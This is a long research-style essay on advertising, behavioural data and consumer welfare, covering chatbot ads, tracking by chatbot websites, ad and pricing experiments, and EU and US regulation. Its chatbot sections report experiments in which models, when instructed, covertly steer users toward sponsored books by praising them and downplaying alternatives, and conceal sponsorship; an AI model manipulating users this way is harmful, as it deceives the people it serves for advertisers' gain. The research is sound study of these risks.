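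Outsiders have checked some of this. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examined who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an audit by a team including all three found that ChatGPT shows ads below its responses, separate from the generated text. That supports the visible part of the pledge, but an ad's position can't show whether advertising has influenced the wording of the answer above it.

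OpenAI's description also covers only how the software runs, not how the company trains its answer model or decides which version to release. Two systems can serve the same revenue target even if they share no code.

### What other companies do

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles companies' official positions as of May 2026. The table shows five of them.

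| Service | Where ads appear | What the company uses to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer | The conversation and, with personalisation on, past chats |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation in that session |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below or, in some markets, within the overview | The auction and signals it already uses for search ads |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed in chats | Chats may help choose ads on Meta's other services |
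| Claude | Nowhere | Not applicable |

Google has changed its existing business the least. Advertisers don't bid separately for space in AI Overviews, because Google draws on campaigns they have already bought.

Meta's approach is almost the reverse of OpenAI's. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking may see no ad in the chat but later see one for boots on Instagram. The conversation contains no sponsored message for them to distrust, and they may never connect the ad with what they typed. Meta also has a commercial reason to want chats that reveal people's interests, even if it never sells ads beside them. Its published positions don't show whether it trains Meta AI to draw out such information.

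Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of ads, that advertisers won't influence its answers, and that those answers won't include product placements users didn't ask for. This removes one incentive to steer users towards products, but not the incentive to flatter them.

Microsoft has published the most technical detail about its ads. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Copilot that decides whether to show ads before deciding which ones. Annotators read 30,000 conversations and judged, following Microsoft's guidelines, whether an ad would help. In one example, a user asked which shade of concealer would suit them. The annotator decided against an ad because the user wanted advice and the assistant could give it.

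The researchers used these judgments to train a model through reinforcement learning. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with the annotator, loses 1 for missing a suitable moment, and loses 2 for showing an ad where the annotator wouldn't. If p is the probability that the annotator would show an ad, showing one earns 3p − 2 points on average and not showing one earns 1 − 2p, so showing the ad is better only when p is above 60%. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 50%, so the larger penalty makes the model more cautious about showing ads.

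Once the system decides to show ads, another model writes search queries and picks three ads. This model is trained with rewards for relevance and variety. The researchers don't describe any reward for revenue, but they measured it when they tested the system on Copilot's users for 20 days. Revenue per thousand impressions rose by 22%. Ad coverage, a measure of how often ads appear, rose by 74% over the previous system, even though the new one has a cautious rule about when to show ads. The researchers report no other results from the live trial, so it isn't clear whether users found the additional ads helpful or annoying.

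All of this training is for the ad models, and the researchers don't describe training Copilot to write answers that produce more revenue. However, the ad system processes each answer before it searches for ads, and an answer that names particular products or places can create an opportunity to show one. The wording of answers therefore affects ad revenue even when nobody at the company has tried to use it that way.

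### What chatbot websites send to other companies

*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular chatbot websites by opening an account on each, typing "pregnancy test near me" and recording the browser's outgoing traffic. Seventeen of the sites sent information to at least one outside company, and 12 loaded outside advertising services.

In most cases, the information didn't include the conversation itself. Fifteen sites sent outsiders the chat's web address or identifying number, which can let a company link several pieces of data to one conversation without reading it. Three lesser-known services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors saw. The privacy policies of all three list some of the companies they share data with, but not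 Clarity.

This kind of sharing also occurred on Claude, which has no ads. Claude's website put a word from the prompt into the page title, and a customer-support tool from another company, Intercom, collected the title along with the user's name and email address. Claude's privacy policy does list a broad set of outside companies. The researchers found no conversation content or identity going to outsiders in the private modes that seven of the chatbots offered.

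Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai were the three services that contacted no third parties. Duck.ai doesn't track its users. Google and Meta, however, run two of the world's largest advertising businesses and don't need to send the data anywhere else, so counting third parties may make them look better than they are.

The audit used one prompt per chatbot, in one browser, so it could have missed data sharing that happens only in longer conversations or in mobile apps. Like the audit of Echo speakers, it couldn't track the data after it reached its recipients, so it doesn't show whether anyone used the data to target ads or train a model.

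### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a chatbot's own recommendations favour advertisers, which none of these documents or audits shows. The participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

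Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other versions, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these versions included a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in another the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

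The detection column is based on the share of the books each person named as promoted that were sponsored. It gives the average across people, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The last column shows how far the share of people who kept their book fell, in percentage points, once they learned about the sponsorship.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection | Fall in keeping the book |
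|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About 5 |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 |
| Chatbot told to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% | About 5 |

When the search page ranked sponsored books higher, people picked one 22.4% of the time. Choosing at random would have given about 20%, so the ranking had no clear effect. The headline comparison is therefore between strong persuasion by a chatbot, at 61.2%, and a form of advertising that barely worked. Putting sponsored books first in the chat didn't do significantly better than the search page, so talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The increase came from the instruction to persuade, which worked about equally well with all five models.

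The chatbots praised sponsored books and tailored their descriptions to the reader. They also made the alternatives sound worse, by adding caveats or giving them only a flat sentence or two. This was more closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book than praise was, though the researchers didn't vary these tactics separately. Outright false claims were rare, so an auditor looking for lies would miss most of the persuasion, such as a short description of a rival book that looks harmless on its own.

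The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, but the difference could be due to chance. With groups of about 400 people, the result is compatible with anything from no effect to a fall of roughly 12 points. The labelled group also took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, more than half the people who saw both the warning and the labels chose a sponsored book. The labels didn't stop the chatbot from arguing for those books, and it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

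### Whether the readers lost anything

To measure how much people valued the books they had chosen, Salvi and his co-authors offered them a dollar to give up their book. Between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the version, and the differences could be due to chance. By this measure, people persuaded to pick a sponsored book liked their choice as much as anyone else did. When people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the versions with persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

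This result suggests that persuasion did little harm here, but the test wasn't very sensitive. The books cost $7.40 on average and most people still preferred a dollar, so many of them can't have cared much which book they got. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random from titles that Goodreads users had voted among the best of their decade, and the chatbot offered them only when they closely matched the reader's request. Sponsored books were therefore about as good as the others. In Acemoglu and his co-authors' model, users lose when a platform promotes products that look better than they are. A real advertiser with a poor product and a high profit margin has more reason to pay for persuasion than one whose product would sell without it.

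The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can steer people towards sponsored products. This is a form of surplus extraction if it takes sales from better or cheaper products. The experiment doesn't measure how much value readers would lose in a real shop, where they would also be spending their own money.

### What the experiments imply about real chatbots

The researchers told the models to persuade, and no major company says it gives its models that instruction. Qiu and Mei knew of no documented commercial system that auctions places inside the text of an answer. ChatGPT's ads also differ from every version in the experiment because they appear below the answer and are not supposed to influence it. The 61.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's ads.

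Other experiments have the same limitation. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), by Addison Wu and colleagues, examines how language models handle conflicts of interest between users and advertisers. Pouryousef and colleagues summarise its results, reporting that models told to put sponsors first favoured sponsored items and could conceal the sponsorship. They also describe experiments in which AI agents, which choose products or carry out tasks for someone, were less likely to pick an item labelled "Sponsored". This reluctance weakened when the instructions said the agent was working for a booking platform.

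These findings show that a company could put advertising into a chatbot's answers with a few lines of hidden instructions, without retraining the model or collecting more data, and that most users wouldn't notice. Company policy is therefore what keeps advertising out of the answers, and users have to take most of that policy on trust.

The persuasion experiment may be a better guide to a newer kind of ad. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking an ad. A business presumably wants its agent to sell. Users choose to start these conversations and should know who is paying, but the weak effect of labels on book choices suggests that knowing may not protect them much.

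Paid content can also reach a chatbot's answers without the chatbot company selling it. AI agents often call outside tools, for example to search a shop's stock, and the model reads what the tool returns. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for ads among 101,363 open servers that provide such tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and found evidence of ads in only 0.57% of them. Of the 6,499 ads they examined, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, so a model could pass on a paid recommendation without any sign that it was paid for. This is still a small problem, but separating ChatGPT's own ad system from its answers would not prevent it.

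### How ad revenue could shape answers without an instruction

Suppose a company tests 20 small changes to its answer model over a year, none of them meant to sell anything. By chance, ten of the changes each raise the share of answers that name a product by one percentage point, and the other ten each lower it by the same amount. If ad revenue plays no part in deciding which changes to release, these effects should roughly cancel out. But if the company uses ad revenue to choose between versions that otherwise perform equally well, it releases the ten that increase product mentions, and the share might climb from 20% to 30%.

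In this example, the influence comes entirely from the launch metric. Nobody has told the model to sell, and the ad system can stay in its own code. Ben Gomes feared this kind of influence at Google when colleagues wanted to increase the number of searches. A broader metric could have a similar effect. If the company judges changes by how much free users chat, and each chat brings in ad revenue, it may favour answers that invite another question.

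User satisfaction surveys wouldn't reliably detect this. In the book experiment, chatbot users were more satisfied than search page users, even when the chatbot was steering them. Qiu and Mei cite research in which people rated answers with embedded ads as at least as helpful as answers without ads. OpenAI says its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience have stayed strong, and gives this as a reason for expanding its ads. That is reassuring about visible ads, but such measures could stay high while answers slowly became more commercial.

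OpenAI has not said in its announcements whether it considers ad revenue when deciding to release a new answer model. This is a plausible way for ads to influence answers, but there is no public evidence that it happens. Internal launch reviews would be the most direct evidence. If they listed ad revenue or ad coverage among the results for a new answer model, the pledge would be weaker than it sounds, even if OpenAI's statements about separate software were true.

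Evidence from outside is harder to get. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(product recommended, with the commercial intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

Outsiders can estimate the first by asking a chatbot the same question many times. They usually can't observe the second, because the company doesn't offer a version of its model developed without advertising. Comparing free users' answers with paying subscribers' might reveal a hidden instruction that applies only to free users, but if both groups used the same model, it wouldn't show whether ad revenue had influenced which model the company released.

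Researchers could run some partial tests. Advertisers could start their campaigns on randomly chosen dates while researchers checked whether ChatGPT began to recommend their products more often in its ordinary answers. If OpenAI keeps its pledge, the campaigns should make no difference. Researchers could also compare topics, since OpenAI keeps ads away from health but allows them near travel. Suppose the share of answers naming products rose across successive models by 6 percentage points for travel but only 1 point for health. The 5-point gap would be suspicious, but it wouldn't be proof, because users may simply want more product advice about travel.

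OpenAI could run a much better test itself. It could keep a random group of users on models chosen without looking at any advertising measure, then compare how often those models and the standard ones recommend products, and whose products they recommend.

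## Market data: who gains from behavioural data

Since 2013, Facebook has shown no feed ads to a random group of one in 200 users, who stay in the group for as long as they have an account. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to estimate how much the ads reduce other users' welfare.

In spring 2022 the researchers offered users in 13 countries a random sum, from $5 to $100, to deactivate their accounts for a month. Meta would later pay some of those who accepted, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. Among the 53,083 who answered, the median user with ads needed $31.04 to do so, compared with $31.95 for the median user without ads. The difference could easily be due to chance.

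Both sums are about ten times the $3.18 a month that Facebook earned per user worldwide, so by this measure users gained much more from Facebook than the company did. Part of each sum may compensate users for leaving while others stay, as Bursztyn and colleagues found with TikTok and Instagram.

The estimate for the ads themselves is imprecise. The results are compatible with ads lowering Facebook's value to the median user by as much as $3.06 a month or raising it by up to $1.25. A loss of $3.06 would be nearly as large as the company's average revenue per user worldwide, though much smaller than the roughly $16 it earned per user in the United States and Canada. Users who saw ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook but did not value it measurably less, which is another sign that time spent is a poor measure of value.

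The experiment compares ads with no ads, so it can't show whether targeted ads are better or worse for users than untargeted ones. Users who regret buying something they saw in an ad also may not count that against Facebook. Four of the seven authors were Meta employees, and a fifth worked there during the research.

### Shoppers and small sellers on Alibaba

Removing the data instead of the ads is a more direct test. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and co-authors, reports an experiment run with the Chinese shopping company Alibaba on more than half a million customers. For a randomly chosen group, Alibaba's home page stopped using personal data, such as past clicks and purchases, to recommend products.

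People in that group clicked on recommendations 75% less often and spent 81% less, according to USC Marshall (2023), Sun's business school. The recommendations concentrated on fewer products. Large, well-known sellers lost little, while small sellers of unusual products lost the most. Purchases fell most among women, people new to the site and people in smaller cities and towns.

This is strong evidence that behavioural data can help shoppers and sellers find each other, but weaker evidence of how much shoppers gained, because lost spending isn't the same as lost surplus. If someone would have paid at most $30 for a $28 lamp that they no longer see, sales fall by $28 but the shopper loses only $2. They may also find the lamp by searching, or buy one elsewhere. Alibaba also removed the data from a system built around it. Given time, its engineers could probably have made better recommendations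 without personal data.

### What advertisers pay for an extra customer

Meta's advertising models learn partly from off-site data, the records of purchases and browsing that other companies send it. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much worse ad campaigns would perform without this data. The experiment covered more than 100,000 advertising accounts, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

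Wernerfelt and colleagues found that the median cost of gaining an incremental customer, someone who would not have bought without the ad, was $38.16 with off-site data and $49.93 without it. At those costs, a $1,000 budget brings in about 26 incremental customers with the data and 20 without it. A shop that earns $45 from each one would make money on its ads in the first case and lose money in the second. Small advertisers lost disproportionately more without the data. One of the four authors works at Meta and another used to work there.

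In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. This policy, called App Tracking Transparency, gave researchers a test that Meta didn't control. When people refused tracking, Meta could no longer easily connect a purchase on a shop's website with the ad that came before it. Without a correction, an ad that had worked would go into the training data as one that had failed.

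*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, by Aridor, Che and colleagues, found that click-through rates fell by 37% on Meta ads designed to bring in purchases. Online shops moved some of their spending to Google, but those that had relied heavily on Meta still did worse. The latest version of the paper (Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that their revenue was 8% to 40% lower than that of less exposed firms, depending on the method. Smaller shops bore most of the loss.

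Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026), in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, warn against reading too much into these figures. The losses are growth the shops missed out on, and they apply to firms unusually dependent on Meta. France's competition authority nevertheless cited the research as evidence of the harm Apple's policy had done. Moradi and her co-authors argue that judging what shoppers lost would require knowing what the affected shops were selling. If some of them had used precise targeting to sell poor products at high prices, their customers may have been better off without the ads. Other research they cite lends this idea some indirect support, as it found that Apple's policy substantially reduced fraud complaints.

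Other evidence suggests that shoppers benefit from effective ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Daniel Deisenroth and co-authors, who found that when digital advertising in the US became less effective, markets became more concentrated and product prices rose. Small shops that can't afford to find customers put less pressure on large ones to keep prices down. Deisenroth is a Meta employee, so this finding, too, needs independent confirmation.

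Apple's policy doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to the supply of apps. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2023) write in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* that advertising technology companies had predicted substantial harm. Moradi and colleagues report that the number of apps fell at first but later rose above its earlier level.

### How much of the gain Meta keeps

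An advertiser may not keep all of the nearly $12 per customer that the data saves. If ads work better for everyone, every advertiser can afford to bid more, and part of the saving goes to Meta through higher auction prices. In a field experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang that Moradi and colleagues describe, the advertising platform contributed 4.35% of the profit from the ads but charged the merchant about 8.12% of it.

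Advertisers could resist such charges if they had an equally good alternative. But *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency*, which discusses the results of Aridor and his co-authors, concludes that other advertising networks were poor substitutes for Meta even after its ads had become much less effective. Google's search advertisers similarly kept paying when Google raised its prices.

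Company accounts also suggest that the platforms do well. In 2022, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, had operating margins of about 25%, compared with roughly 11% for the advertising industry. The gap could come from data, scale or a lack of competitors. Moradi and her co-authors acknowledge that few researchers have measured how platforms and everyone else divide the gains from targeting.

Meta has also started using off-site data to personalise people's feeds and inform its AI's answers, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*. None of the estimates for advertisers includes the value of this use.

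### Prices and sellers behind targeted ads

A shopper who clicks on a well-targeted ad may have been able to find something better. To test this, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022), in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, asked 487 Americans to visit websites that tend to show behavioural ads and send in links to three ads each. This produced 1,169 usable products, and for each one the researchers found a competing product in ordinary search results.

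The competing products were 10% cheaper on average. The advertised products also came more often from sellers rated F by the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that grades businesses partly on how they handle complaints. But cheaper products may be worse, and participants rated the advertised ones slightly higher for quality.

For about half the products, other sellers offered exactly the same item, which allows a fairer comparison. The advertised price was about 8% below the average price on the first page of search results and about 8% above the lowest. Clicking on the ad was therefore better than picking another seller at random, but worse than looking for the best deal. The paper's abstract mentions only that the ads had higher prices for identical products. On a $44 item, the median price in the sample, the best deal would have saved about $3, which some people would gladly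 pay to avoid comparing prices.

A second experiment with 493 people, which Schnadower Mustri and colleagues (2023) added in a later version of their paper, again found worse sellers and higher prices in the ads. The price gap between the ads and search results was 25% this time, according to Li Jiang's slides for a discussion of *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*. The experiment also found that the ads were more relevant than random products because people had already searched for the advertised items. If so, the ads often reminded people of things they had found themselves and can't have saved them much searching.

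The researchers estimated consumer surplus from people's stated willingness to buy. Random products produced the least surplus. Search results produced slightly more than targeted ads once the researchers accounted for seller quality. Ads targeted with behavioural data thus seem to serve consumers better than random products do, but not better than search results.

Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2024), in slides for *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, acknowledge that these results come from display ads in the Chrome browser and may not apply to ads on social media or phones. They also point out that large sellers dominate search results, so ads give small sellers a way to reach buyers. This is consistent with what happened to niche sellers on Alibaba. A policy that helped shoppers find the lowest price could make it harder for a new shop to get noticed.

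The argument over targeted ads draws on a small group of researchers. Meta employees helped write several of the papers that find benefits, and Acquisti helped write several that question them. Meta has the more obvious financial interest, but it also has data and experiments that nobody else could produce.

### Paying to be seen on Amazon

In *Algorithmic attention rents*, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato (2024) look for rent extraction in the order of results on a page. A rent here is profit beyond what a company could earn in a competitive market, usually because it controls something scarce, such as shoppers' attention on a shopping site.

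O'Reilly and his co-authors measure attention rents by starting from a platform's organic results, which its own system ranks as best before the company adds ads or favours its own products. If the best kettle for a search would come first in the organic results but appears fifth because four sellers paid to be above it, the platform has taken attention from the shopper and sold it to those sellers.

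They offer this as an alternative to Zuboff's account because people often like personalisation and it is hard to separate acceptable uses of data from unacceptable ones. Data still matters in their theory because it can give a platform such a large lead that the company can make the page worse without losing people to a competitor. Google's 2020 study of its search quality was consistent with this.

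*Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, 2024) argues that sellers on Amazon increasingly have to pay for shoppers to see their products. Shoppers rely on the ranking to make choices for them, so they may keep clicking on inferior products near the top. In more than 2,000 searches, the ads among the three most-clicked products were 17% more expensive on average, and a third less relevant, than the organic results among them. Price and relevance also made less difference to clicks in the five most prominent places, four of which were usually ads.

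The products differed, so this doesn't mean that shoppers paid 17% more for the same thing. The organic order isn't a neutral benchmark either. Amazon bases it partly on past clicks and purchases, so a good new product starts near the bottom, and an ad may be the only way for it to be seen. Once an ad has brought in some sales, the product's organic position can rise, so the benchmark itself partly reflects advertising.

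Sellers pay more to advertise on Amazon than they used to. Around 2021, the average cost of a click on a search ad rose from 86 cents to $1.27 in about a year, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is adding more lucrative sponsored products ads to its search results*. If one click in ten leads to a sale, the advertising cost per sale would have risen from $8.60 to $12.70. Amazon's advertising revenue grew from $31 billion in 2021 to $56 billion in 2024.

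Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Burying Organic Search Results* compares these ads to the slotting fees that shops have long charged manufacturers for shelf space. Sellers spend some of the money to reach customers they would not otherwise have reached, and the rest on positions they used to get for free. The second kind of spending is a fairly clear case of surplus extraction. Revenue figures can't show how large each part is, or how much of the cost sellers have added to their prices.

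This kind of extraction depends more on control of the page than on personal data. Amazon could sell the top four places to the highest bidders without knowing anything about the shopper.

### Personalised prices

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023) reports the best-known field experiment on personalised pricing. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, economists at the University of Chicago, ran it with ZipRecruiter, an American job-advertising site whose customers are mostly small and medium-sized businesses. In 2015 the site charged new customers $99 a month. For the experiment, it showed them random prices from $19 to $399.

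Dubé and Misra used the results to train a model that predicted how likely a business was to subscribe at each price, based on what it had entered when it registered. The personalised price is the one with the highest expected profit. If a business has a predicted 25% chance of subscribing at $99 and a 15% chance at $249, the expected revenue is about $25 at $99 and $37 at $249, so the site should charge $249. As in an ad auction, profit is considered only after the prediction is made. The researchers then tested the prices on new customers.

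Charging everyone the best single price would have raised profit by 55% over the $99 price. Personalised prices raised it by another 19%. More than 60% of customers paid less than they would have under the best single price, but total consumer surplus fell because the customers who paid more lost more in total than the others gained.

Whether a customer gained from personalised pricing depends on which price is used for comparison. The best single price was far above the $99 ZipRecruiter had been charging, so a customer who paid less than the best single price could still have paid much more than before. Most of the increase in profit came from finding that ZipRecruiter had been charging too little, which didn't require a different price for each customer.

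Dubé and Misra's simulations suggest that giving the seller more detailed data doesn't always make customers worse off, which agrees with what Bergemann, Brooks and Morris proved in theory. But Dubé and Misra's experiment used answers on a form rather than records of behaviour. It also involved one company selling to businesses, so it can't show what would happen if several grocers used such data to sell to households.

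In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings from an inquiry into companies that help others set prices, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The staff found that these companies had worked with at least 250 clients, including grocers and clothing shops. Their pricing tools could use a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping carts.

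The findings show that companies could buy such tools, but not how often they used them to charge individuals different prices or whether customers paid more overall. The staff used hypothetical examples to protect business secrets. In one, a shop that identifies someone as a new parent shows them more expensive baby thermometers first. This is steering rather than personal pricing because each thermometer costs the same for everyone, but it could raise what the parent pays just as effectively.

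### Random price tests

Different prices for the same product don't prove that a company is using personal data. In December 2025, Consumer Reports, the Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union published an investigation of Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. They had 437 volunteers check the prices of the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. An item's highest price was on average 13% above its lowest, and in some cases 23%.

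Instacart said that it and its retail partners were running random tests and that the prices did not depend on personal data. The investigators found no evidence that personal data affected the prices. Instacart ended the tests later that month.

In a purely random price test, one shopper might pay $4.79 for eggs while another pays $3.99, but people who seem rich or desperate are no more likely to get the higher price. The company still gains because it learns how many people buy at each price, which it can use to raise or lower the price for everyone.

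A random test can also be the first step towards personalised prices, as it was at ZipRecruiter. If Instacart combined the results with shoppers' purchase histories, it could train a model to predict who would still buy the eggs at $4.79. There is no public evidence that it did this.

To distinguish the two practices, investigators would have to vary shoppers' purchase histories as well as record prices. They could create many new accounts, give half of them a history of buying expensive food, and compare the average prices the two groups see. Iqbal and colleagues took a similar approach with ad bids and Echo speakers. Random tests would leave the averages about equal. A persistent gap would suggest that the company was using the histories.

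### If every company lost the data

Most of the experiments with companies took data away from some customers or advertisers while everyone else kept it. Suppose two shoe shops in a town use targeted ads, and each attracts 50 of the 100 people who want boots. One shop then loses its data, and its sales fall to 40.

If the other shop picked up the ten missing customers, the data had only been moving buyers between shops. Taking it away from both would return each to 50 sales, and neither would have to pay for targeting. But if those ten people never found boots they liked, taking the data from both shops would leave 20 people without boots. The first shop's sales figures are the same in both cases. Moradi and colleagues suggest that many merchants may be in the first position, having to buy targeted ads because their competitors do, though they acknowledge there is little evidence on this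 for behavioural ads.

The same problem affects estimates for publishers, the websites that show the ads. In a test by Google, publishers earned 52% less from people whose browsers blocked cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise a browser. A separate analysis of one media company's sales found that cookies may have raised revenue by as little as 4%. Part of the difference may arise because advertisers in Google's test could spend their money on people they could still track. If they couldn't track anyone, they would have to advertise to untracked readers, advertise elsewhere or spend less.

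Apple's policy came closer to a market-wide change, but advertisers could still turn to Google's search ads and Android phones. A study of the policy can show which firms gained or lost relative to others, but not what shops would charge, or which shops would exist, if no platform had the data.

Some gains and losses don't appear in prices. Company sales figures leave out the $31 a month that Facebook is worth to the median user and the time a shopper saves when Alibaba recommends the right lamp. They also don't distinguish a regretted purchase that nobody returns from a good one. Moradi and her co-authors describe a field experiment in which people who installed ad blockers regretted fewer purchases, while people who removed theirs became less satisfied with their recent purchases.

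## Law and regulation: which rules have changed what systems are trained to do

Lawmakers and courts can stop a company from recording clicks, combining them with other data or training models on them. They can also regulate a model's training objective, regulate how the company uses the model's predictions to shape a feed or set a price, or make the company share click data with competitors. Only rules about the training objective directly require a different one, though any of the other rules might lead a company to change it.

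By early December 2026, there was little public evidence that a rule had led a company to adopt a new label, new ranking weights or a new launch metric. Rules had changed which data companies could use, and settlements had limited how long some teenagers could spend on an app. The European Commission had also begun to press TikTok to change the signals behind its feed.

### Consent to collect and combine data

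The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" (preventing fraud, for example) that the person's own interests don't outweigh. The GDPR also restricts reusing data for new purposes, but a company with a legal basis is largely free to choose what its models predict.

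Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied how the GDPR affected a company that collects data for online travel sites. The company could observe about 12.5% fewer people, but it could track the rest for longer, and its predictions of their behaviour did not get significantly worse. One likely reason is that some of the people who now refused tracking had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies. Each deletion made one person look like two, so the data was cleaner without these people.

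Much of the GDPR's burden seems to have fallen on smaller companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology companies by about 15% soon after the law took effect, and that Google's share of the remaining business grew. Rebecca Janssen and co-authors estimated that about a third of the apps in Google's app store left and that launches of new apps fell by half. A privacy law can therefore strengthen the companies that already have the most data.

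The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids part of this problem by applying only to the largest platforms. Since March 2024 these platforms have needed consent to combine a person's data across their services. If the person refuses, the platform must offer them a less personalised but equivalent service.

Meta first argued that its contract with users allowed it to personalise ads, and later that it had a legitimate interest in doing so. After European regulators and the EU's highest court rejected these arguments in 2023, it told users to accept personalised ads or pay about €10 a month for a version without ads. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA because this "pay or consent" model offered no free version that used less data. By then Meta had added a "less personalised ads" option, which relies mainly on what people look at during one session and details such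 as their age and location. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to offer Europeans a new choice between full and more limited personalisation from January 2026.

Rules that keep people's histories out of ad models change the training data but not the objective. Suppose half of the people who see an ad for boots have a 10% chance of clicking it and the other half have a 2% chance. A model with access to their histories can tell the two groups apart, while a model without them does best by predicting 6% for everyone. Both models are still trained to predict clicks accurately, as measured by log loss, and the auction still multiplies their predictions by advertisers' bids. But without the histories, more people who don't want boots will see the ad, which is the loss of personalisation that Meta and small advertisers warn about.

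Meta also made some ads unskippable for a few seconds for people who chose less personalised ads. A company that loses the use of data can try to recover the revenue by taking more of its users' attention.

### Permission to train on public posts

In May 2025 Meta was about to start training its AI models on the public posts and comments of adult users in the EU. A German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency injunction, and the court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI, noting that the posts were already public and that users could object or make their posts private. It also found that Meta was not breaking the Digital Markets Act's rule on combining data, because it was not linking one person's records from different services. A court in Schleswig-Holstein turned down a similar request that August because it saw no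 urgency.

These were preliminary proceedings, so another court could reach a different conclusion after a full trial. But the dispute was only about whether Meta could use the posts, and the training objective would be the same with or without them.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to clarify the law through its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The package would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, give people an unconditional right to object, and reduce the number of cookie banners. Changes to the GDPR need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Supporters say simpler rules would help small companies that can't afford much legal advice, and privacy groups say the package would weaken people's control over their data, but neither side's preferred version would specify what companies must train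 their models to do.

### Deleting models built on unlawful data

A company that has to delete unlawfully collected data may still profit from a model it trained on that data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has therefore ordered several companies to delete the models as well. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, along with any models developed with customers' photos. The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from the maker of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. In 2023 it obtained them from Ring, over customers' videos, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops.

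It's hard to check that a company has complied with an order to delete a model. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which exposes it to penalties for lying but doesn't technically verify the deletion. An inspector who found no trace of the model on the company's servers couldn't rule out a copy elsewhere. A newer model might also have learned from the old one's output. The FTC has not published an independent audit showing that any of these companies destroyed a model.

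Deletion orders don't change the training objective either. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already released another face recognition model that used none of the photos. Their main benefit is probably deterrence, since a company that expects to lose a valuable model has a reason to collect data lawfully.

The legal scholar Tiffany Li has warned that forcing companies to delete models could hurt small companies most. A start-up may have only one model and no money to train another, while a large company can rebuild. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that these regulators could also require a company to erase a model if less drastic measures wouldn't work.

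### Feeds that don't use a person's history

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that isn't based on profiling. TikTok users who choose this option see videos popular in their area and around the world. Their own history no longer affects the ranking, but other people's behaviour still does, because it determines which videos are popular. The DSA also doesn't stop a platform from using what these users watch to train the models behind everyone else's feeds.

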